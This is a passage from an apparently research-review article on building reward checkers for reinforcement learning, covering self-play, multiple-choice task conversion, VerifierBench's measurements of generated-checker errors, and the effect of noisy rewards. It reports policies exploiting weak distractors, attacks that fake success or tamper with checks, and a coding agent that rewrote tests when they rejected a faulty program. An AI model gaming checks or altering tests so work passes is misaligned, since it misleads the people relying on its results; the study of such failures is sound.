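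Showing the proposer the unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. A version without either the judge or the unsolved problems did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Keeping the proposer fixed prevented it from gaming the reward, but the solver soon ran out of useful problems.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) show that, under certain assumptions, a proposer that moves at random between related theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially, provided the theorems are sufficiently well connected. They also propose rewarding diversity to stop the proposer from producing needlessly complicated theorems.

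Self-play may also have trouble teaching a model things it can barely do. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained a model separately for each hard programming problem, using related problems that the model wrote itself and the same difficulty reward as Explorer-Zero. Most of the improvement came within ten steps, and there was almost no improvement on problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts.

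Bailey and colleagues' longer run was somewhat more encouraging. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of their problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of these, though it took 8 million attempts, including attempts at problems it had invented.

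## Golden Goose: turning free-form text into multiple-choice questions

A program can check a proof written in Lean, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which it can't check. Nor can it check a textbook's explanation of a chemical reaction or a web page about a security flaw. Golden Goose, a method from NVIDIA, hides part of such a text and has the policy pick the missing part from a list of lettered options. The checker then only has to compare the chosen letter with the correct one.

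Lu and colleagues give GPT-5 a text and ask it to remove several consecutive steps that are important to the reasoning. The removed passage becomes the correct answer. GPT-5 also writes at least ten wrong alternatives (distractors) that resemble the original in style and length. The policy receives the text with a gap and nine options in random order.

One Golden Goose example comes from a chemistry textbook question about adding ammonia to a copper sulfate solution. The textbook's answer explains that ammonia acts as a weak base and generates hydroxide (OH⁻), then gives three equations. GPT-5 hid the first equation, in which ammonia reacts with water to form ammonium and hydroxide. The policy still gets the other two, in which hydroxide and copper form a solid that dissolves in more ammonia.

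### 700,000 questions

The main dataset has over 700,000 tasks. They come from an Olympiad mathematics forum with many full proofs, nearly 12,000 university textbooks, and rStar-Coder questions that have solutions but no tests.

Lu and colleagues measured how many of these tasks were still informative for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had exhausted most of its old training set. The model attempted each task 16 times. About 70% of the new tasks produced both passes and failures, compared with about 25% of the old ones. That adds more than 450,000 usable tasks.

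The comparison is biased toward the new tasks because the model had already trained on the old ones. Mixed results are also weak evidence that a multiple-choice question is good. A model guessing at random would answer about 85% of nine-option questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts (1 − (8/9)^16).

### Why the policy doesn't write the missing step

Golden Goose uses multiple choice instead of having the policy write the missing passage and a judge compare it with the original. When Lu and colleagues tried that approach on the maths tasks, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on over 83% of them, mainly because it ignored the instruction to fill the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. They also wanted to avoid the cost of running a strong judge throughout training.

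The 83% mostly reflects how badly one small, heavily trained model follows instructions, and a better model might cope. Guessing also explains part of the contrast with multiple choice, since a model guessing at random would fail all 16 attempts on only 15% of nine-option questions. Lu and colleagues' figures show that open-ended filling gave this model little to learn from, but not that a judge would have scored it badly.

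### Reviving a model that had stopped improving

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the old tasks for 333 steps, until its progress stalled. They then continued in two ways, with the old tasks alone or with the new ones added:

| Area | After 333 steps | 156 more steps, old tasks only | 270 more steps, new tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (six benchmarks) | 71.65 | 70.36 | 73.83 |
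| Coding (six benchmarks) | 53.46 | 53.89 | 55.70 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.39 | 62.87 | 66.79 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 76.11 | 76.24 | 76.39 |
| Logic puzzles (Reasoning Gym) | 80.10 | 81.06 | 81.28 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 2.27 points with the new tasks and a loss of 0.79 without them, which equal the average changes across the first three rows. Lu and colleagues also take the improvement on logic puzzles, which the new data doesn't cover, as a sign of broader reasoning skill, but more training on the old tasks raised puzzle scores almost as much.

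The gains in maths and coding are more interesting because those benchmarks require the model to produce an answer or a program. But the model kept training on the old tasks, which also require this, so the experiment doesn't show what training on multiple-choice questions alone would achieve.

### The cybersecurity test

Lu and colleagues also tried the method in cybersecurity, which had no public dataset for RLVR. They gave GPT-5 scraped web pages and had it extract or summarize a useful passage, then hide part of it. Many of the gaps were easy to fill from context, so they dropped every question that the model being trained answered correctly in all 16 attempts. About 180,000 tasks remained.

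After 100 steps on these tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three cybersecurity benchmarks rose by 4.44 points, from 74.55 to 78.99. Most of the gain came from CTI-MCQ, a threat intelligence benchmark, where the score rose from 63.44 to 73.79. The other two scores rose by 2.27 and 0.70 points.

All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so part of the gain may come from the model getting better at the format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how misleading such gains can be. It compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on maths. On multiple-choice tests outside maths, the average gain was 22.5 points with widely used scoring programs, but only 4.0 with a program that also recognized answers stated in plain text. Most of the larger gain came from the trained models putting their answers in the box that the widely used programs checked.

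A pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe showed almost none of this effect. The cybersecurity model had also learned to follow instructions before the experiment, so it probably had less to gain from formatting. But a test with written explanations would give better evidence of whether it had learned about security.

### What a guess earns

A blind guess among nine options passes 11% of the time. Suppose the policy knows the answer with probability p and guesses otherwise. Its pass rate is

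p + (1 − p)/9

The policy can often do better than a blind guess by ruling out some options. If it can rule out six, the 9 in the formula becomes a 3:

| Chance of knowing the answer | Pass rate, blind guess | Share of passes that are guesses | Pass rate, six options ruled out | Share of passes that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 75% |
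| 25% | 33% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 56% | 10% | 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 91% | 1% | 93% | 4% |

The problem is therefore worst on hard questions. If one rollout in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, whether the answer came from reasoning or luck. Lucky guesses favour no particular line of reasoning, so their effects should mostly average out over many questions. But a habit of spotting bad options works repeatedly, so training reinforces it.

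### Ruling out bad options

Lu and colleagues found that with only three options, most questions were too easy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. Using nine options made it harder to check them all for flaws within a fixed output length. A model allowed longer outputs could presumably still do so.

Four of the options in the ammonia question show how little chemistry this can take:

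| Option | Do atoms and charges balance? | Does it produce hydroxide? |
|---|---|---|
| NH₃ + OH⁻ ⇌ NH₂⁻ + H₂O | Yes | No |
| NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + e⁻ | No | No |
| NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻ (the original) | Yes | Yes |
| NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + O²⁻ | No | No |

Counting atoms removes two of them. The sentence before the gap states that ammonia generates hydroxide, which leaves only the original.

Wording can also give an answer away. In a cybersecurity question about attacks on shared folders, an experienced test-taker would distrust the distractor in which operations "always" degrade and the one in which an attacker can stop a victim from creating any file, even in private directories. A policy might also learn to distinguish the option a person wrote from those GPT-5 wrote, although GPT-5 sometimes rewrites the whole passage first. Showing a model the options without the text would reveal how much they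 give away, but Lu and colleagues report no such test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites several studies in which models used such shortcuts to score well on other multiple-choice tests.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied how distractors affect training. They write the chance that flawed reasoning still leads to the right option as

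(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for bad reasons, such as weak distractors. Adding options reduces only the second term, while improving the distractors reduces s.

To test the effect of quality, they cut ten-option questions down to two, keeping the right answer and one distractor. They trained separate models with the distractor that the model chose most often when it was wrong, the one it chose least often, or a random one. All were then tested on ten options:

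| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| All ten options | 58.61% | 50.07% |

Weak distractors clearly hurt performance, but the strongest were barely better than random ones. Training on all ten options gave the highest scores, partly because the test also had ten options. When the test had two options instead, models trained on two beat those trained on ten by 3 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen.

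Guo and colleagues also measured how often a rollout passed despite flawed reasoning. A judge assessed the reasoning, and people verified its verdicts. The rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten.

### Distractors that are correct

A checker can also reject a correct choice. In one of Lu and colleagues' coding examples, a forum user's program crashes because it doesn't reserve memory properly for a grid of numbers. The original answer reserves room for five integers in each row, while one distractor reserves room for five pointers (memory addresses). On ordinary computers a pointer takes up at least as much space as an integer, so the program would run correctly with the distractor and at worst waste some memory. The multiple-choice checker marks this choice wrong, although a unit test would pass it.

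Guo and colleagues measured a narrower version of this error. They had a model write new distractors for 5,000 medical exam questions over seven rounds. For 222 of the questions (4.44%), it wrote at least one that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". A second model caught these, but it was told to flag only options identical in meaning. It could have missed a different answer that was also correct, so the true share of questions with a correct distractor may be higher.

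Golden Goose has no equivalent check. For the maths, science and coding tasks, Lu and colleagues judged GPT-5's questions good enough to use without further processing. The original passage can also be wrong, since forum solutions are sometimes incomplete, but the checker still counts whatever GPT-5 removed as the correct answer.

Making distractors harder can make this problem worse. Guo and colleagues' method, Iterative Distractor Curation, keeps a distractor only if the model being trained sometimes chooses it, and replaces the least chosen one whenever the model chooses a new candidate more often. This rule would tend to keep an option that is actually correct, so the method depends on the second model to remove it.

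With that safeguard, the method raised average scores across five medical benchmarks. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.62% after training on the improved questions and 40.89% after training on the originals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 51.90% and 49.45%. The improved questions also beat three ways of converting the originals to short-answer form, but four of the five benchmarks were multiple-choice. On the fifth, PubMedQA, where models write a short answer, Qwen2-7B did best with the improved questions, but Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse after training on them than before any training.

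### Choosing the better of two responses

Golden Goose needs a text that contains a right answer, which rules out tasks such as writing a story. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses such tasks with pairs of responses labelled as better and worse in earlier datasets. The policy receives the request and both responses in random order, reasons about them and chooses one. A program compares its choice with the label.

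A program computes the reward, but the label it checks against is a preference that a person or model expressed before training. If the label is wrong, the checker rewards the wrong answer. A random guess also passes half the time.

The team compared this with ordinary training on a reward model's scores. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 on seven open-ended benchmarks, 3.29 points more than with the reward model. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2.0 and a creative-writing test. The gain was 2.30 points for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and 0.50 for a model without built-in reasoning.

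These results suggest that practice in comparing responses can improve a model's own writing. However, training only on choices made the policy's outputs very short, so Zhang and colleagues added a small amount of ordinary training, weighted at 0.1, in which the policy wrote responses and the reward model scored them. The comparison doesn't show how much this addition contributed. Training directly on the same pairs with DPO, a method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, reached only 33.77.

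### Short answers from documents

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) and *UloRL* (2025) both describe converting existing multiple-choice questions into questions without options, so that the policy can't earn rewards by guessing.

*Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates short-answer questions directly from documents. A model first discards documents with too little content or context. It then assigns each remaining document a subject and up to three kinds of reader, such as a patient or a medical expert, and writes questions for each kind of reader. Every question must make sense without the document and have a short answer, such as a date or a name. Another model checks that the document supports the answer and that the question doesn't reveal it. About a million documents yielded 1.2 million questions.

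A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 150,000 of them averaged 52.1% across seven benchmarks, up from 47.6%. The best comparison model, which learned to predict the text of cleaned-up documents, reached 48.7%. Cen and colleagues estimate that their method needs up to 100 times fewer tokens (pieces of text) than such training, but they count only the tokens in the source documents, not those the policy wrote during its attempts. They also didn't train a comparison model on any other reinforcement learning dataset.

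A free-text answer can be correct in many wordings, so the checker again has to recognize them. Cen and colleagues use a language model to decide whether the policy's answer matches the stored one, so the reward isn't programmatic, and they say the model's cost is an obstacle to larger runs. Comparing two short answers is at least much easier than judging an essay. *ARES* (2026) describes a later pipeline that also writes a scoring guide for each question, which allows longer answers but gives the judge more to do.

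Short-answer questions teach reasoning better than they teach conversation. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. Some of the prompts were questions that an earlier project had converted from web documents:

| Prompts | Source of the reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
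|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | Answer matching by a model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The type of training barely affected the maths and coding scores, but the conversation score varied widely. Training on more questions didn't close the gap. A model the earlier project trained on 230,000 web questions scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

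### Recognizing a step and producing one

The policy has less to work out in a Golden Goose task than in a short-answer task. Someone writing a proof has to choose an approach, decide what to establish first and notice when an argument fails. In a Golden Goose task, most of this work is already done in the text around the gap. The policy may still derive the missing step before comparing the options, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

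In a test of another skill, recognizing an answer was easier for models than producing one. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five models the same questions about long recordings in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In 19% of cases, a model passed the multiple-choice version but failed the open-ended one, while the reverse happened in 6%. Models passed both versions in 21% of cases and failed both in 15%, and in the rest they earned partial credit on the open-ended version. These models hadn't trained on such questions, so the result doesn't show whether practising multiple-choice questions improves open-ended answers.

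Golden Goose's coding results are the best evidence that the method can help, since the model chose missing lines in training and wrote whole programs in the tests. Lu and colleagues also included proofs and long textbook explanations, the kinds of text they most wanted to use, because ordinary checkers can't score them. There is no similar evidence for these, since none of their 15 main benchmarks requires a model to write either one.

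## VerifierBench: how often generated checkers are wrong

Golden Goose's checker only compares two letters, but most agent tasks need a checker written for that task. Few teams that generate such checkers have measured how often the verdicts are wrong. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 19 models.

Each model works as an agent on 222 tasks. It receives the instruction and access to the environment, just as it would if it had to solve the task, but no reference solution. It writes a checker and may test drafts on attempts that it makes up itself. Yin and colleagues then run the finished checker on 4,993 cases that the agent never saw:

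| Type of case | Correct verdict | Cases | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | 222 | The benchmark's own solution |
| Valid variant | Pass | 1,344 | Different formatting, or another route to the goal |
| Ordinary error | Fail | 2,629 | A missing step or one wrong value |
| Attack | Fail | 798 | Faked signs of success, or interference with the check |

The tasks come from six existing benchmarks. For 95 tasks, the checker has to judge function calls. Another 80 depend on an environment's state, such as an exchange in τ²-bench's shop, and 47 require fixing a bug from SWE-bench Verified.

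### Two rates and one score

For each task, Yin and colleagues calculate the share of valid cases that the checker accepts and the share of invalid cases that it rejects. They average both rates across tasks and combine them:

score = valid cases accepted (%) + invalid cases rejected (%) − 100

A perfect checker scores 100. A checker that rejects everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, and so does one that accepts everything. A crash, a timeout or a missing checker counts as a wrong verdict, so a model that never produced a working checker would score −100.

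The 19 models rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid cases but accepted only between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid ones. The table shows seven of them:

| Model | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
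| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 3.6% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

Every model was worse at accepting valid cases than at rejecting invalid ones. Crashes and timeouts explain some of the shortfall, but for every model, most of the valid cases that didn't pass received an explicit fail.

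The results vary a lot by type of task. These are averages over the 19 models, with the best single score in the last column:

| Type of task | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Environment state | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On function calls, eight models' checkers were better at accepting valid cases than at rejecting invalid ones. Every model's checkers accepted less than half of the valid cases on state tasks.

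A low rate of accepted attacks does not necessarily mean that a checker is good. On code tasks, checkers from 17 of the 19 models accepted almost no attacks, but their scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9. GPT-5.1's checkers accepted no attacks on code tasks, but they accepted no valid patches either.

### Replaying an attempt to find its result

State tasks are harder in VerifierBench than in many training pipelines. τ-bench's own checker reads the final database directly, whereas a generated checker in VerifierBench receives a record of the agent's actions (or, for AppWorld, the agent's code) and has to replay them to find the resulting state. It can fail before it checks the database. In one retail task, GPT-5.6 Sol's checker treated a tool's reply as structured data, but the reply was a bare user ID, so the checker rejected all nine valid cases without replaying any of them.

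Direct access to the state seems to help. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets checkers query copies of services such as Slack and Box from before and after an attempt. Checkers written by two DeepSeek models would have scored about 93 and 85 on VerifierBench's scale. Direct access is only part of the explanation, because the tasks and models differ from VerifierBench's and the agents could debug their checkers on the starting state.

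These checkers were still sometimes too strict. On tasks involving collections of records, DeepSeek Flash's programs accepted 77.8% of valid results and 3.5% of invalid ones. The same model used as a judge accepted 98.6% of valid results, but also 31.7% of invalid ones.

### Checkers that reject everything

In detailed records for nine models, Yin and colleagues found that checkers that failed every case of their task, valid or not, produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of all false rejections. An acceptance rate of 64% therefore doesn't mean that each checker wrongly rejects about a third of valid solutions.

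A separate batch of 222 checkers by GPT-6 Astra shows the same split. Of these, 123 accepted every valid case, 76 accepted none, and only 23 accepted some but not all. Seventy-five of those 76 also rejected every invalid case.

A single correct solution would have exposed all 75, because a checker that rejects everything also rejects the reference solution. The published averages allow an estimate of what would be left if a pipeline dropped them:

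| | All 222 checkers | Without the 75 that rejected everything |
|---|---|---|
| Valid cases accepted | 64.0% | about 97% |
| Invalid cases rejected | 95.0% | about 92% |
| Attacks accepted | 7.3% | about 11% |
| Score | 59.0 | about 89 |

Dropping the checkers that fail a test on a reference solution would remove most false rejections, but the pipeline would lose a third of its tasks. It would not remove any false acceptances, and the rate of accepted attacks would rise because the dropped checkers had never accepted one.

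### The query missing from a list

One of τ²-bench's banking tasks shows how a checker can end up rejecting everything. A customer wants to close a credit card, and the agent has to submit an application for another card and record the reason for the closure. The agent may also run a query that looks up the customer's past disputes without changing any data.

GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a checker to catch agents that made unrelated changes to the customer's account. The checker rejected any attempt that used a tool outside its list of allowed tools, but the list left out the dispute query. All nine valid cases included that query, so the checker failed them all as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", without replaying any of their actions.

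GPT-6 Astra tested the checker with an attempt it considered correct, but the attempt didn't use the dispute query, so it couldn't have revealed the gap in the list. The attempt also never passed, because the agent had already used up its allowance of actions in the environment and the checker, unable to replay the attempt, returned a fail. GPT-6 Astra delivered the checker anyway, acknowledging in its final message that it hadn't confirmed a correct attempt would pass.

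Yin and colleagues traced the errors of 16 checkers, written for 12 tasks, to an unjustified condition of this sort. For eight of these checkers, no correct attempt had passed during the agent's own tests. One of the eight had to identify three office items in an order, but its keyword list lacked "headphones", so it found only two and rejected all nine valid cases.

In the other eight cases the agent's tests succeeded, but they used only solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. In a task from the web framework Django, the agent's checker rejected any patch that edited a file called `__init__.py`, to stop patches from tampering with the tests. Files with this name are a normal part of Python software, and the correct fix edits one. The agent's own test patch edited a different file and passed, and more test patches to that file would have passed too.

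The ban wasn't needed for security. Another checker written by the same model protected only the test files, and it still accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones.

Yin and colleagues picked these 16 checkers to explain failures they had already seen, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is. They recommend tracing every condition in a checker to something the task requires, then testing it with an attempt that differs in a way the task permits. They didn't try out this advice.

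### Agent software and reasoning effort

An agent is a model plus the software that runs it and supplies its prompts and tools. All 19 scores come from agents running in a program called Pi. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in Pi and 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest score among the study's 36 combinations of model and software. Four GPT models scored between 4.1 and 26.6 points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in Pi.

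These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the software. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, used high reasoning effort in Claude Code but apparently had reasoning switched off in Pi. Yin and colleagues also generated each checker only once, so small differences between models or programs may be due to chance.

A retail task in which a customer wanted to exchange a pair of earbuds shows one way an agent's working methods can affect its checker. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange in the environment and stored the resulting state for comparison, and its checker accepted all nine valid cases. In Pi, it wrote down the steps it expected to work but did not manage to run them, and its checker accepted none of the valid cases.

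Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high made little difference to its overall score, which rose by 0.5 points in Pi and fell by 1.3 in Claude Code. Scores on code tasks rose slightly, while scores on state tasks fell by 5.4 points in Pi and 3.6 in Claude Code.

The study's limit on actions may explain the drop. Each agent could run code in the environment up to 20 times per task, for exploration and testing combined. In Pi, GPT-6 Astra went from hitting this limit on 4 of 127 state and code tasks to hitting it on 77. At high effort, it used all 20 runs on 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks before it started writing the checker. A pipeline with a higher limit might benefit more from extra reasoning.

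*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with VerifierBench, varied the software more systematically. One model, GLM-5.2, wrote checkers in seven existing programs, again without a reference solution. On τ²-bench, one of the benchmarks used, agreement with the benchmark's own verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

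Veritas extends one of these programs, OpenCode, by giving the agent a description of the evidence the checker will receive, a searchable library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks, such as keeping each check as loose as possible. Agreement on τ²-bench rose from 0.56 to 0.79. The lead over the best existing program was 0.06, smaller than the 0.08 difference between two runs of that program.

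The nine principles mattered most. Without them, agreement fell to 0.25, because the agent used the extra information to add conditions that rejected correct attempts. Even with all three additions, the checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions for a newer version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Better instructions help, but the checkers still need to be tested on a known solution.

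### Faults in the benchmarks' own checkers

Yin and colleagues needed reliable labels for their hidden cases, so they audited the source checkers, which came with the six benchmarks and a seventh, Terminal-Bench, that they excluded after the audit. They gave each case an intended verdict and compared it with the source checker's. They ran each checker repeatedly to see whether its verdict changed, and looked for cases with identical content but opposite labels. They also confirmed that each verdict belonged to the right version of the case and the checker.

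The last two steps tested the cases themselves. First, each of three useless checkers had to get at least one case wrong: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. Yin and colleagues then altered the source checkers' conditions one at a time, in 1,410 ways, and required each alteration to change the verdict on at least one case.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks:

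| Source | Tasks removed | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | Skipped tests counted as passed |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | A browser that failed to start counted as a successful check |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Verdicts changed between runs |
| BFCL v4 | 5 | Answer key contradicted the rules on optional arguments |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | Misread test output, and full credit when no tests were counted |

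These 37 were all the Terminal-Bench tasks in the collection. But one fault in the code that reads test results accounts for 35 of them, so the total of 45 doesn't mean that one in six tasks was badly designed.

Most of these faults cause false acceptances, whereas generated checkers' errors are mostly false rejections. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own audit. On 23 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the official checker gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. On another 33, it rejected that agent but accepted at least one attempt with a skipped step or a slightly wrong value. On 36 of 106 tasks, DeepSWE's hand-written checkers gave full marks to a reference patch with a piece missing.

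VerifierBench's labels come from the source checkers that survived the audit. Altering a checker's conditions can't reveal a requirement it never had, so a surviving checker could still be too lenient. A generated checker that is rightly stricter could then lose points. Such labeling errors can't explain much of the main result, though, since most false rejections came from checkers that rejected even the reference solution.

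### Where the result applies

VerifierBench's results apply most directly to pipelines in which a model writes a checker from only the task and environment, and nobody tests the checker on a known solution. Agent World Model is the closest example, although the model that wrote its checkers also designed the database and so had more information about it. The results also apply to tasks taken from real users' requests, which usually come without a solution.

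VerifierBench is a poor guide to the error rates in pipelines such as OpenSWE, SWE-smith and CrossEnv, which run each checker on a reference solution. The AI company Reflection goes further in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For command-line tasks, the reference solution must earn full reward in all five runs, which removes checkers that reject everything. A script that does nothing must also earn zero in all five runs, which removes checkers that accept everything.

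Reflection considers these tests necessary but insufficient, partly because an agent may solve a task differently from the reference solution. It therefore also drops tasks that a strong model never solves. Another agent then tries to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and Reflection drops every task where that agent succeeds. Only this last step directly targets the accepted attacks that a test on a reference solution misses.

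A reference solution can also mislead the model that writes the checker. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, gave four coding agents a correct program and one written requirement, and asked them to write tests for that requirement. On 15% to 27% of the 291 tasks, the tests rejected a program that met the requirement, often because they checked for details of the program the agent had been given.

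These figures probably overstate the problem for training. Zhong and colleagues' alternative programs each met the requirement in question but deliberately broke another one. A training checker has to enforce every requirement, so it should reject such programs. In a subset of 100 tasks, the tests rejected the correct program itself on 0% to 15% of tasks.

Zhong and colleagues then repeated those 100 tasks with a faulty program in place of the correct one, without telling the agents. Claude Opus 5's tests had caught the fault on 66% of the tasks when the model worked from the correct program, but caught it on only 33% when the model worked from the faulty one. If its tests rejected the faulty program, the model usually treated the tests as wrong and changed them.

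## What checker errors do to the model being trained

VerifierBench measures how often a checker's verdicts are wrong, but not how those errors affect a policy trained on them. Some errors only slow learning, while others can teach the policy to give wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey includes 46 studies that trained a policy, conclude that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger an error than on how often the checker errs.

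### How much signal the errors leave

Let a be the false-acceptance rate among wrong attempts and b the false-rejection rate among correct ones. A correct attempt then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong attempt earns a. The difference is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that ignores the attempt has a J of 0, whether it passes everything, fails everything or passes attempts at random. J is negative if wrong attempts pass more often than correct ones.

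GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so only the difference between correct and wrong attempts matters. Suppose the policy cancels the order correctly in a quarter of its attempts, and the checker has a false-acceptance rate of 0.2 and a false-rejection rate of 0.1:

| | Perfect checker | Checker with J = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a correct attempt | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward for a wrong attempt | 0 | 0.2 |
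| Average over all attempts | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Correct attempt, relative to the average | +0.75 | +0.525 |
| Wrong attempt, relative to the average | −0.25 | −0.175 |

The errors shrink the values in the last two rows to exactly 70% of their original size. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors raise from 0.433 to 0.484, so the final advantages are about 63% of what they would be without errors.

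Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. If w is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

Everything except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually almost disappear. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. If J is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. Checker errors that leave J positive therefore change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

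To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed some of the verdicts. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. These are the scores after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs:

| J | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
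| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction matches the theory in every row. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisier runs would have caught up. They might never catch up if training includes a KL penalty, a common addition that keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the policy then settles at a level that depends on J.

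At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues say this supports their predictions for late training, but they predicted the opposite, that the model's errors would disappear faster when there are no false rejections. The formula explains the result early in training, when most answers are wrong. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.56 with only false rejections and 0.68 with only false acceptances. With only false rejections, rewards are rare but always go to correct programs. With a false-acceptance rate of 0.7, about five in six rewards go to wrong ones.

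The theory also treats errors as independent, but real errors tend to cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group of rollouts, where independent errors would give 0. If a checker rejects the format of every correct answer to one question, that group provides no training signal, rather than a weaker one. Part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between questions.

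### How much random error a model tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed every reward for a random share of the questions. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, J is only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

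Another of their experiments suggests why the errors mattered so little. They ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the model's reasoning grew too long to fit in the space allowed. The model could evidently solve many of these problems already, and training mostly brought out that ability.

Checker errors have done more harm to other models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models withstood bad rewards on tasks they were already good at, but not on others.

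The benchmark may also overstate the ability of Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had already seen MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave it stable gains. The 72.02% is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a policy has not yet learned, which are the main reason for generating new environments.

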